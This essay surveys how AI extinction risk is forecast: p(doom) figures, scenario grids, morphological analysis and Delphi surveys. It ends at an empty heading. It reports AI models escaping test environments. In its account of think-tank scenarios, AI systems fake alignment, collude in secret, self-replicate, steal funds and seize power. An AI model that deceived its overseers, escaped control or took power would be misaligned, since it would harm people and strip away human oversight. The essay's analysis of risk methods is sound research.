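# Scenarios and Probabilities in Forecasting Extinction Risk from Advanced AI

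## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

Forecasting extinction risk from advanced AI means estimating whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, how it could happen, and how likely it is. In one research tradition, futures scholars write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold, usually without saying how likely each one is. In the other, forecasters ask people to estimate the probability of an outcome by a given date. In the AI industry, such an estimate is called p(doom), short for "probability of doom." Estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

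The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Financial Express pointed out that this was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Hubinger later called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems start to improve themselves.

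That same week, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* These remarks are hard to reconcile, since a person who cannot estimate a risk has no obvious way to rule out 1%. A charitable reading is that deep ignorance does not justify confidence in a low number.

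Critics objected to the number itself. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, with some way to prove or disprove them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in the same report that the details of how AI would kill everyone don't matter, because a self-improving system would find methods humans can't imagine. His position makes Khlaaf's demand harder to meet, because disproving any one route to extinction would not disprove his claim.

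### Outcomes and dates

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. Many extinction scenarios begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but studies set different thresholds for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Expert surveys often ask instead about machines that outperform humans at every task. The choice of definition can greatly change the forecast. In one survey, the median date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median date for machines with the required abilities.

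The outcomes also need careful definition. *Extinction* is the death of all or nearly all humans. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, set the threshold at a population below 5,000. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which AI systems keep power forever and people live on without a say in it. *Catastrophe*, in the tournament's sense, is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild with no permanent loss. A lasting AI takeover that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe. The same forecasters can therefore give very different probabilities for different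 outcomes. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave 2.1% for an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century and 0.38% for extinction.

"Doom" can mean any of these. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in September of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)." In response, Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what outcome could be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is the usual candidate, but readers have to supply their own answer because the phrase doesn't specify one.

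Two people can agree about the future and still report different probabilities. Suppose both see a 25% chance that AI takes control of the world and a 40% chance that, if it does, everyone dies. One reports 25%, the chance of a takeover. The other takes the question to be about extinction, multiplies 0.25 by 0.40, and reports 10%. A similar difference may lie behind two figures that ran side by side in the press. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," as Axios recalled in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans within ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) presented the various estimates, including Amodei's, as different numbers on the same claim, although Amodei's phrase specifies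 neither a death toll nor a deadline.

Dates do as much damage. If the yearly chance of an event is constant at *h*, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. A 10% chance over ten years then corresponds to about 1% a year, and to only 4% over the four years to 2030. Both The Irish Times and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, turned Hubinger's "next decade" into 2030. A 10% chance by 2030 would imply about 23% over the full ten years, so the slip more than doubled his claim. (The constant rate is a simplification. Hubinger's fear concerns systems that do not exist yet, so on his view the danger presumably rises with time.)

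Hinton's own estimates cover different outcomes and periods. In 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, according to Madhyamam. In another interview, reported by Fortune, he gave the same range for AI taking over, which people might survive. His 10% answer on *Newsnight* concerned the death of everyone within a decade. At a constant rate, that comes to 27% over 30 years, which is above his 2024 range. Comparing only the percentages would make his estimate seem steady or lower. He also told *Newsnight* that he now expects the danger within ten years, rather than 30 to 50, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

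### Possible, plausible, probable

Much of the September argument mixed three kinds of statement that need different evidence. One is that an outcome is possible, meaning that at least one route to it breaks no physical law and meets no insurmountable obstacle. In Scientific American, a RAND scientist described how a team of three examined only this question about extinction, asking whether AI could kill everyone and not whether it would try. Calculation can sometimes settle whether an outcome is possible. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* holds up this case as a model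 for AI. The negative result was so useful because it brought the probability to zero, while proving that ignition was possible would have shown only that the probability was above zero.

A scenario is plausible if its steps fit what people know about technology and institutions well enough that an informed person would not dismiss it. This is a judgment, and informed people disagree about scenarios of AI doom. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own argument requires only the commonsense observation that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and will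 at some point pass humans. Planners can act on a plausible scenario without first agreeing on its probability, as Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan.

A probability needs a defined event, a date and an argument for each step leading to the event. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) separates the prediction that dangerous capabilities will exist by 2030 from the predictions that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity. Multiplying guesses for the steps can mislead because the steps may depend on one another. Three steps at 50% each have a joint probability of 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if whatever causes the first also causes the other two.

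Even when the event and date are specified, people mean different things by the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that subjective credences, or personal degrees of belief, can help a person compare and update beliefs. He objects to publishing them because most listeners hear an expert's percentage as a measurement. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* reports Hinton's reply in October 2026 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his figure unscientific. Hinton said he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, much as nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. On that account the number is a warning and would be odd to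 grade as a forecast, but its accuracy still matters because the car comparison only works if 10% is at least roughly right.

### What each group can claim to know

Futures scholars claim the least about odds. They are skilled at noticing what form the future might take, which a good numerical forecast can miss. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a case from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who met strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. The strategists had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still have been no help. A futures scholar can say which developments fit together and which an organization has overlooked, but the method doesn't produce probabilities.

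AI researchers know how the systems work and how quickly they are improving, but this knowledge applies more to the early part of a path to extinction than to the later parts. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a lethal virus depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Herbert Lin of Stanford University said in the same report that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts within AI either. Shendruk quotes a survey of thousands of AI researchers, which notes signs that such experts are not accurate forecasters.

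Safety researchers, who study how AI systems escape control and how to prevent it, have direct evidence for the premise that alignment is unsolved. Marks wrote that the field has only methods that nudge models toward better behavior, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. This evidence alone does not show that every human will die by 2036. Some critics suspect a commercial motive for the warnings because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and a commercial motive would have no bearing on whether they are true.

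Superforecasters are generalists with a public record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, which the other groups lack. Their record is on short-range questions, which is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones, and also that estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless."

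Forecasters would still disagree even with better definitions. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

### Why nobody can look up the answer or check it

Most risks have a base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable past cases. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* gives two examples of risks that anyone can calculate. The rules of Britain's National Lottery imply that a ticket wins some prize about once in 4.9 tries. Counts of road deaths, more than a million a year among some eight billion people, give a crude yearly risk of about 0.01%. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no rules to calculate from and the event has never happened. No AI system capable of causing it has yet existed, so there have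 been no real trials either.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of extinction from AI depends on the choice of comparison class. The rule estimates the chance of an event as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* occurrences in *n* trials. With no trials, it gives one half, which only reflects the assumption built into the formula. If an analyst counts a hundred earlier technologies as trials, none of which killed everyone, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. But the two sides disagree about whether AI is comparable to technologies such as the steam engine and the telephone. Hinton is alarmed because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves.

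Waiting to see what happens does not help either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of the superforecaster, made forecasts accountable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford remarks that "set a deadline and wait" is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade scores 0.01 if humanity survives and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance scores 0.000001 or 0.998. Only survivors can calculate the scores, so the lower forecast will always have the better score on record, whether the true risk was one in a thousand or one in three.

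Survival would not refute the higher number either. A 10% forecast gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving, so people alive in September 2036 will have learned little about whether Hubinger was right. Forecasters can test their probabilities for ordinary events by pooling many forecasts, since about ten of every hundred events forecast at 10% should happen, but they can't do this for extinction.

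Claims about events short of extinction can still be tested. Davila Montenegro argues that researchers can analyze the risk without a historical frequency by investigating mechanisms and testing components, and that a credible forecast should state which observations would change it. This could partly meet Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims. Tetlock has joined a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable, and Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger ones from them. How much we can learn depends on whether large disasters have the same causes as small ones. If superintelligence would fail in ways that weaker systems never do, as Soares believes, a good record on small losses would be weak evidence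 about extinction.

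## Building sets of scenarios from driving forces

Scenario planners start by asking which forces will shape the coming decades. They then work out what state each force could be in and combine compatible states into a small set of contrasting futures. Planners first used the method on nuclear war and the oil market, and some of the habits they formed there, including a distrust of probabilities, carried over into work on AI.

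### Origins in defense and oil

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a young defense analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach degrees of likelihood to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who built up scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew both approaches but adopted neither. Above all, they wanted scenarios to be plausible.

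Kahn influenced Shell directly. In 1967 Wack and Newland took part in an exercise he led at the Hudson Institute, looking ahead to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, describes the two worlds the exercise produced. One had free trade and steady growth, and Shell renamed it the Belle Epoque. The other was a "world of internal contradictions," in which protectionism spread, governments took control of energy and the big oil companies declined and died. Shell's official view of the future at the time came from a computer system for planning cash flow, which looked six years ahead and was often wrong even within that period. Executives shut the system down in the early 1970s.

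The method owes its fame to the oil crisis that followed. Wack claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios let it foresee the price jump after the embargo of 1973–74. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, partly support him. In their account, the scenarios of 1971 and 1972 sketched a shift of market power to the oil-producing countries, and those of 1973 ruled out business as usual a few months before the embargo. *Ghost in a Shell* treats Shell's foresight largely as a myth spread by Wack and his disciple Peter Schwartz. The number of scenarios also calls for caution. Shell issued six in January 1973 and two more nine months later, and there was a fair chance that one of the eight would come close. The better claim for the scenarios is that they made managers consider a supply crisis that the official forecast left out.

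Shell also gave its first set of scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organization. Scenarios can be used to persuade as well as to prepare, and readers can't always tell which was intended.

Shell never quite settled how many scenarios to write. Wack at first accepted any scenario that his team could not rule out by logic, which produced too many to be useful. Early sets contained six or seven. When the planners cut the number to three, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the company normally wrote two. AI studies of this kind all have the same difficulty, because far more futures are logically possible than a reader can keep in mind.

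### Two factors, four futures

A grid is the simplest way to limit the number of scenarios. The planner picks two very important and uncertain factors, reduces each to two opposite states, and combines these into four cells. The planner then writes a story for each cell. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the grid was never core to Shell's practice, although many people associate it with the company. Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted the grid at the consultancy Global Business Network.

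An AI example comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, compare the centre's scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how far a few actors control the most advanced systems. Crossing these two factors might give the following grid:

| | Many actors develop advanced AI | One or a few actors develop it |
|---|---|---|
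| **Gradual progress** | Cheap, specialized tools spread widely | A few firms own tools that everyone depends on |
| **Fast progress** | Rivals race with systems that improve themselves | One developer pulls far ahead of everyone else |

A grid works best when the two factors are roughly independent. If fast progress always left one developer in front, the lower left cell would describe a world that could not exist. The larger weakness for studying extinction is that every other factor can vary within a single cell. If one developer pulls far ahead, the outcome could be great prosperity or the death of everyone, depending on whether its systems share its aims, and the grid puts both outcomes in the same cell. A third two-state factor would separate them but double the number of cells to eight, and ten such factors would produce 1,024 cells.

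Özcan and colleagues use their two axes only as a guide for readers, and they call each scenario's placement approximate. Their five scenarios could not each have their own cell in a two-by-two grid. The centre built them using a method that can handle more than two factors.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis lists the possible states of many factors and removes the combinations whose states contradict one another. According to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015), Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, and people have since applied it to work ranging from engineering design to creative writing.

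A small invented example shows the steps. The analyst first chooses the factors and then lists the states that each could take:

| Pace of the leap to superhuman AI | Who has the most advanced systems | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (decades) | One laboratory | None |
| Moderate (years) | Several companies | National laws |
| Fast (days) | Anyone who wants them | A treaty that confines them to licensed sites |

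A complete scenario takes one state from each column, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The analyst takes two columns at a time and asks whether each pair of states could exist together, rather than judging all 27 as wholes. Ritchey, who has written much of the literature on the method, calls this step a cross-consistency assessment.

In the example, three pairs fail. A treaty that confines advanced systems to licensed sites is incompatible with anyone being able to have them. A leap that takes days leaves no time for the systems to spread to everyone. A single laboratory is unlikely to keep its lead through decades of slow progress, since rivals would catch up. Each failed pair appears in three combinations, one for each state of the remaining factor. One combination (fast, anyone, treaty) contains two of the failed pairs, so the analyst removes eight combinations rather than nine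 and keeps 19.

The three objections differ in force. The clash over the treaty is a contradiction in terms, while the other two are judgments about how the world works. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, separates logical contradictions from such empirical constraints and adds normative constraints, which exclude a combination because of what people value. He advises analysts to use normative constraints with care and label them clearly. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a future that someone disliked for one that could not happen.

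In a larger problem, the assessment can shrink a typical set of combinations by 90% or even 99%, according to Ritchey. An analyst can also fix one state and see what is still possible among the remaining combinations. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes this as using the result as an inference model. In the small example, fixing "anyone who wants them" leaves four combinations out of nine, none of which has a fast leap or a treaty.

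Comparing states in pairs can miss contradictions, because three states can be compatible two at a time and still impossible together. Surviving the comparison means only that nobody found a contradiction. The 19 remaining combinations are not equally likely, so being on the list does not give a combination a probability of 1 in 19.

### Fourteen factors and 15 million combinations

The most ambitious use of the method on AI risk is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022). The three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for the US intelligence agencies. They posted the preprint in November 2022, and the journal *Futures* published the paper in August 2023.

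The study uses 14 factors in three groups. Six concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes and how suddenly. Three concern competition and the main kind of danger, and five concern control, including international governance and technical safety methods. Four factors have four possible states, which the study calls conditions, and ten have three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 complete combinations. The text gives a total of 47 conditions, but the results table and the appendix both list 46. The number of combinations fits 46, so the error seems to be in the text.

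Kilian and colleagues first surveyed people, who rated how likely each condition was and how large an impact it would have on society and security. They approached AI companies, universities, defense and intelligence analysts, online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. People who described their own knowledge as basic gave widely scattered scores, while more experienced respondents gave scores closer to the average.

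Some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Influence-seeking by AI systems | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| One laboratory or government program controls it | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Goal misalignment as the main technical danger | 0.70 | 0.74 |
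| Competitive takeoff | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| International cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A fast takeoff here means a system at about human level turns itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A competitive takeoff takes from many months to less than a decade, while companies and governments race for advantage. The study defines AGI as a system that is as capable and general as humans in all domains and can improve itself further. Influence-seeking means AI systems acquire resources and power as a step toward other goals. Respondents thought this more likely than not and gave it one of the highest impact scores, a result the researchers had not expected.

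Second, the researchers paired the conditions, removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the remaining pairs' scores. Third, they looked for correlations among the conditions and drew them as a network. Two loose communities emerged, one leaning toward slow or widely shared development and the other toward a fast takeoff under central control. Fourth, they grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters using k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is as close as possible to its own group's average. Finally, they assigned each condition to the cluster where it scored highest and wrote a story around each cluster.

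| Future | How AI develops | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and AI of low capability becomes widely available | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Corporations overtake states in power as AI improves steadily | About 2042 to 2062 | Society changes faster than institutions can manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI agents interact and adapt across digital networks | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals in systems that nobody controls as a whole |
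| Emergence | A fast takeoff occurs in a secretive Asian program during an arms race | Before about 2042 | Power-seeking and hidden misalignment |

The study rates Balancing Act lowest for impact. It rates Emergence very high for impact but somewhat unlikely. Emergence is the closest of the four to the standard story of AI doom, but its description sets out the conditions for a disaster and does not describe them leading to human extinction. The survey had no question about extinction. An impact score of 0.88 is a judgment about security and stability that nobody can convert into a number of deaths.

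### Averages and probabilities

The study combines likelihood scores by averaging them, which can give impossible results. In one example, AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. This is higher than the score for AGI alone, but two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is by itself.

If these numbers were probabilities, 0.53 would be impossible for both events together. Two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens at all, so the probability of both could be at most 0.51. It would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28, if the two events were independent, and could be as low as 0.06 if they overlapped as little as possible.

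The distortion is more serious for the conditions that worry safety researchers most. A fast takeoff has a likelihood of 0.45 and influence-seeking has 0.65, so the method would give the combination their average, 0.55, and rate it as more likely than a fast takeoff of any kind. Impact is distorted in the opposite direction, because a fast takeoff alone scores 0.88 but adding influence-seeking lowers the average to 0.86. Most people who fear these two conditions fear them in combination, and averaging cannot show that a system that seeks power is more dangerous if it becomes superintelligent very quickly.

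The gap widens as a scenario combines more conditions. The Emergence scenario combines a fast takeoff (0.45), central control (0.38) and arrival within 20 years (0.42). These average about 0.42, but the probability of all three could be at most 0.38, and would be about 0.07 if they were independent. The true figure would probably lie between these two, since a fast takeoff makes central control easier. Finding it would require asking respondents how likely central control is given a fast takeoff, but the survey's instructions were to judge each condition independently.

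Kilian and colleagues could fairly reply that 0.53 is an index of how seriously respondents took two conditions, and that averaging an index breaks no law of probability. They write that the project "does not aim to predict any specific technological path," they presented the survey to respondents as a ranking exercise, and they took the likelihood scale from a risk-management toolkit. The scores for the three timelines also support this reading, because they add up to 1.51, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives cannot total more than 1. The date ranges overlap by a few years, but not nearly enough to explain the excess.

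Still, the paper also calls the scores percentages, and one caption puts arrival in 20 to 40 years at "almost 70 percent probability." Readers who read the scores as probabilities will draw conclusions that the survey can't support. Rescaling the three timeline scores to add up to 1 would turn 0.66 into 44%, and even that assumes respondents meant to divide up a single total.

The paper reports that 1,120 pairs of conditions remained after the consistency check, but 46 conditions can form only 1,035 pairs, or 981 after removing those that join two states of the same factor. The appendix also defines three superintelligence scenarios, which seem to appear in the network too. Treating them as a fifteenth factor gives 1,119 pairs across factors, one short of the reported total. If this explains the total, the check removed almost no pairs except those within a single factor, and combinations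 that conflict in practice were still included in the clustering.

The clustering does not fix this, because it groups conditions by how similar their scores are, and two conditions can have similar scores without being related. This may be why Accelerating Change combines improving safety standards with intense competition for dominance, which the researchers call less intuitive. The researchers also chose the number of futures, since the algorithm's user sets the number of clusters. The study describes a space of 15 million complete combinations, but the researchers scored only pairs, not any complete combination.

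Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, class the study as cross-impact analysis, a technique that uses expert forecasts of how events are correlated. The label fits the researchers' aim better than the questions they asked, because their correlations come from scores that people gave to separate conditions. For instance, the correlation of −0.9 between accelerants of AI progress and international governance means that ratings of one tended to fall as ratings of the other rose. A forecaster can't infer from this how much a sudden breakthrough would reduce the chance of a treaty.

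The study is more useful as a checklist of questions, such as who develops the technology, how widely it spreads and which safety methods still work. It also shows where respondents saw the greatest danger. Koessler and Schuett give scenario analysis in general a similar role, listing it among the ways to identify risks and turning to other techniques to analyze how likely those risks are.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

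In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations published scenarios, mainly for policymakers, that it built using morphological analysis without a survey of likelihoods. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. These include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a method exists to keep very capable systems aligned, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether the United States and China are in an all-out race. Each factor is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

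In the earlier study, Kilian's respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact score of all. The centre considered a similar factor, a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but left it out of its core list of nine because such a jump matters mostly by making misalignment more likely, and alignment was already on the list. Both positions are defensible, but they lead to different sets of scenarios from similar concerns.

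The researchers then removed combinations by looking at pairs and triplets of factors. Centre for Future Generations staff explain several of these decisions. The researchers dropped an all-out race without automated AI research as unrealistic, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without rapid gains. They also ruled out one developer being a year ahead while the American lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international agreement. This seems to assume that the leading developer is American, since a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would arguably meet both conditions.

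The researchers also left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they did not consider this unlikely, but they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is close to what Ritchey calls a normative constraint, and it means that the published set is weighted toward misuse. The share of scenarios with dangerous open models therefore can't be used as a forecast, because it reflects the centre's priorities.

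The researchers grouped what remained into about ten basic storylines and revised them using comments from a panel of 20 experts. The process borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their anonymous answers after seeing those of others. Some changes were substantial. For example, the first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and the researchers added an ending in which rival blocs hold back from war. They decided not to give the scenarios likelihoods because they wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

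They did add other numbers. The computing power used for the largest AI training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenario with the slowest progress and 3.5-fold in the one with the fastest. Shell's planners used figures similarly, to test whether a story was internally consistent. Such numbers describe conditions inside a scenario, and making them precise doesn't make the scenario more likely.

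The final set, in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | *A bright winter*: AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool | *Decentralised mayhem*: open models feed a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | *The agent economy*: European models offer an alternative to American firms | *Silicon blackmail*: American firms suspend services that Europe depends on |
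| Diplomacy | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty licenses and inspects advanced AI | *Unstable pause*: the US and China resume work with alignment unsolved |
| Arms race | *Hot war*: fighting over Taiwan leads to a nuclear threat | *Multipolar world*: three blocs watch one another under a fragile truce |
| Take-off | *The cognitive revolution*: AI runs a prosperous world that people no longer understand | *Loss of control*: AI systems seize power |

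Only *Loss of control* describes a complete takeover. In early 2032, small drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders within a day, and their replacements all push for more robot factories. People gradually realize that most advanced AI systems had only pretended to be aligned. The systems have conflicting goals, so they negotiate in secret and agree to build a single successor that will pursue a weighted mixture of those goals. They first have to solve the alignment problem to make sure the successor will keep to the agreement, and they do so in six weeks, after humans had failed for years.

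The successor reshapes the Earth for its own purposes. Some of the earlier systems cared about people, so the successor spares safe zones that together cover an area about the size of North America. The people inside are healthy and comfortable as long as they never try to leave. Birth rates collapse, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain.

This is an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost control of its future, but it is not extinction. The number of survivors is 44,000 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000. From about eight billion people, the population declines by an average of about 2.2% a year. At that rate, it would take nearly five more centuries to fall below 5,000, so a forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 or 2200 would have to answer no. The story gives no death toll for the takeover itself, so it is unclear whether the takeover would also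 count as a catastrophe in the tournament's sense.

Other scenarios in the set involve a less complete loss of control. In *The cognitive revolution*, AI systems regularly consult people but no longer act only in human interests, and rogue systems compete for computing power. People are richer than ever and can still decide to slow progress, so the loss may not be permanent. In the main story of *Diplomacy*, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by phishing and stealing cryptocurrency, before its developer and the US military shut it down. In *Take-off*, terrorists use AI to design a virus, but governments contain the outbreak after a few deaths. *Hot war* ends before the outcome is clear, with the United States warning that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

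None of the scenarios ends in extinction, even though the centre calls misaligned advanced AI "existentially dangerous" in its own list of factors. The centre does not explain why, but its audience may be part of the reason, since a policymaker has little to practice on in a world where everyone is dead. Shell avoided sets with an obviously good and an obviously bad future for a related reason. As Wilkinson and Kupers put it, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." The absence of extinction from the set is not evidence that extinction is improbable.

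One takeover in ten endings also does not imply a 10% chance of a takeover. The share depends on how many endings the centre chose to write, which was two for each scenario. If it had added a third ending to Arms race, in which the nuclear threat becomes a nuclear war, the share would have fallen to one in eleven without any change in the danger from AI.

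## Delphi surveys and interviews with experts on AGI

Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to score each condition only once, whereas a Delphi survey lets people revise their answers. The Millennium Project, a futures think tank with more than 70 local groups around the world, used a version of the method in a three-stage study of AGI. Several of the people it consulted fear extinction, but its researchers did not ask anyone in the interviews or the survey how probable extinction is.

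### Rounds, and a survey without rounds

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as an alternative to the committee meeting, where people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. In the first round, the organizer sends every expert the same questions separately, and each expert replies with answers and reasons. The organizer calculates the median and spread of the answers, removes the names from the reasons, and sends everything back to the experts. In the second round, each expert compares their own answer with the group's and revises or defends it. The organizer passes on the new arguments in a third round and can continue until the answers stop changing.

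Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a government will license advanced AI by a certain date, and answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%. The expert at 80% explains that a bill is already close to passing, which the others did not know. Their second answers are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 75%. Suppose instead that the expert at 80% has no special information and comes down only because everyone else is lower, while the others move toward the middle. The second answers might then be 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The range shrinks from 75 points to 45 in the first case and to 20 in the second, so the group that learned nothing seems to agree more, and only the experts' written reasons show why the answers changed.

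In a real-time Delphi, participants log in to a website as often as they like, read one another's comments and edit their own answers until a deadline, instead of answering in rounds. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) used this format for a survey that ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023. The format is quick and lets participants reply to one another. When one participant warned that superintelligence might emerge by stealth, another replied that this was why someone should monitor for early signs. However, a person who first logs in during the last week reads everyone else's comments before answering, so there is no independent first answer to compare with the final one. The Project published only final ratings, so readers cannot tell how many participants changed their answers or in which direction.

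### Fifty-five thinkers and 22 questions

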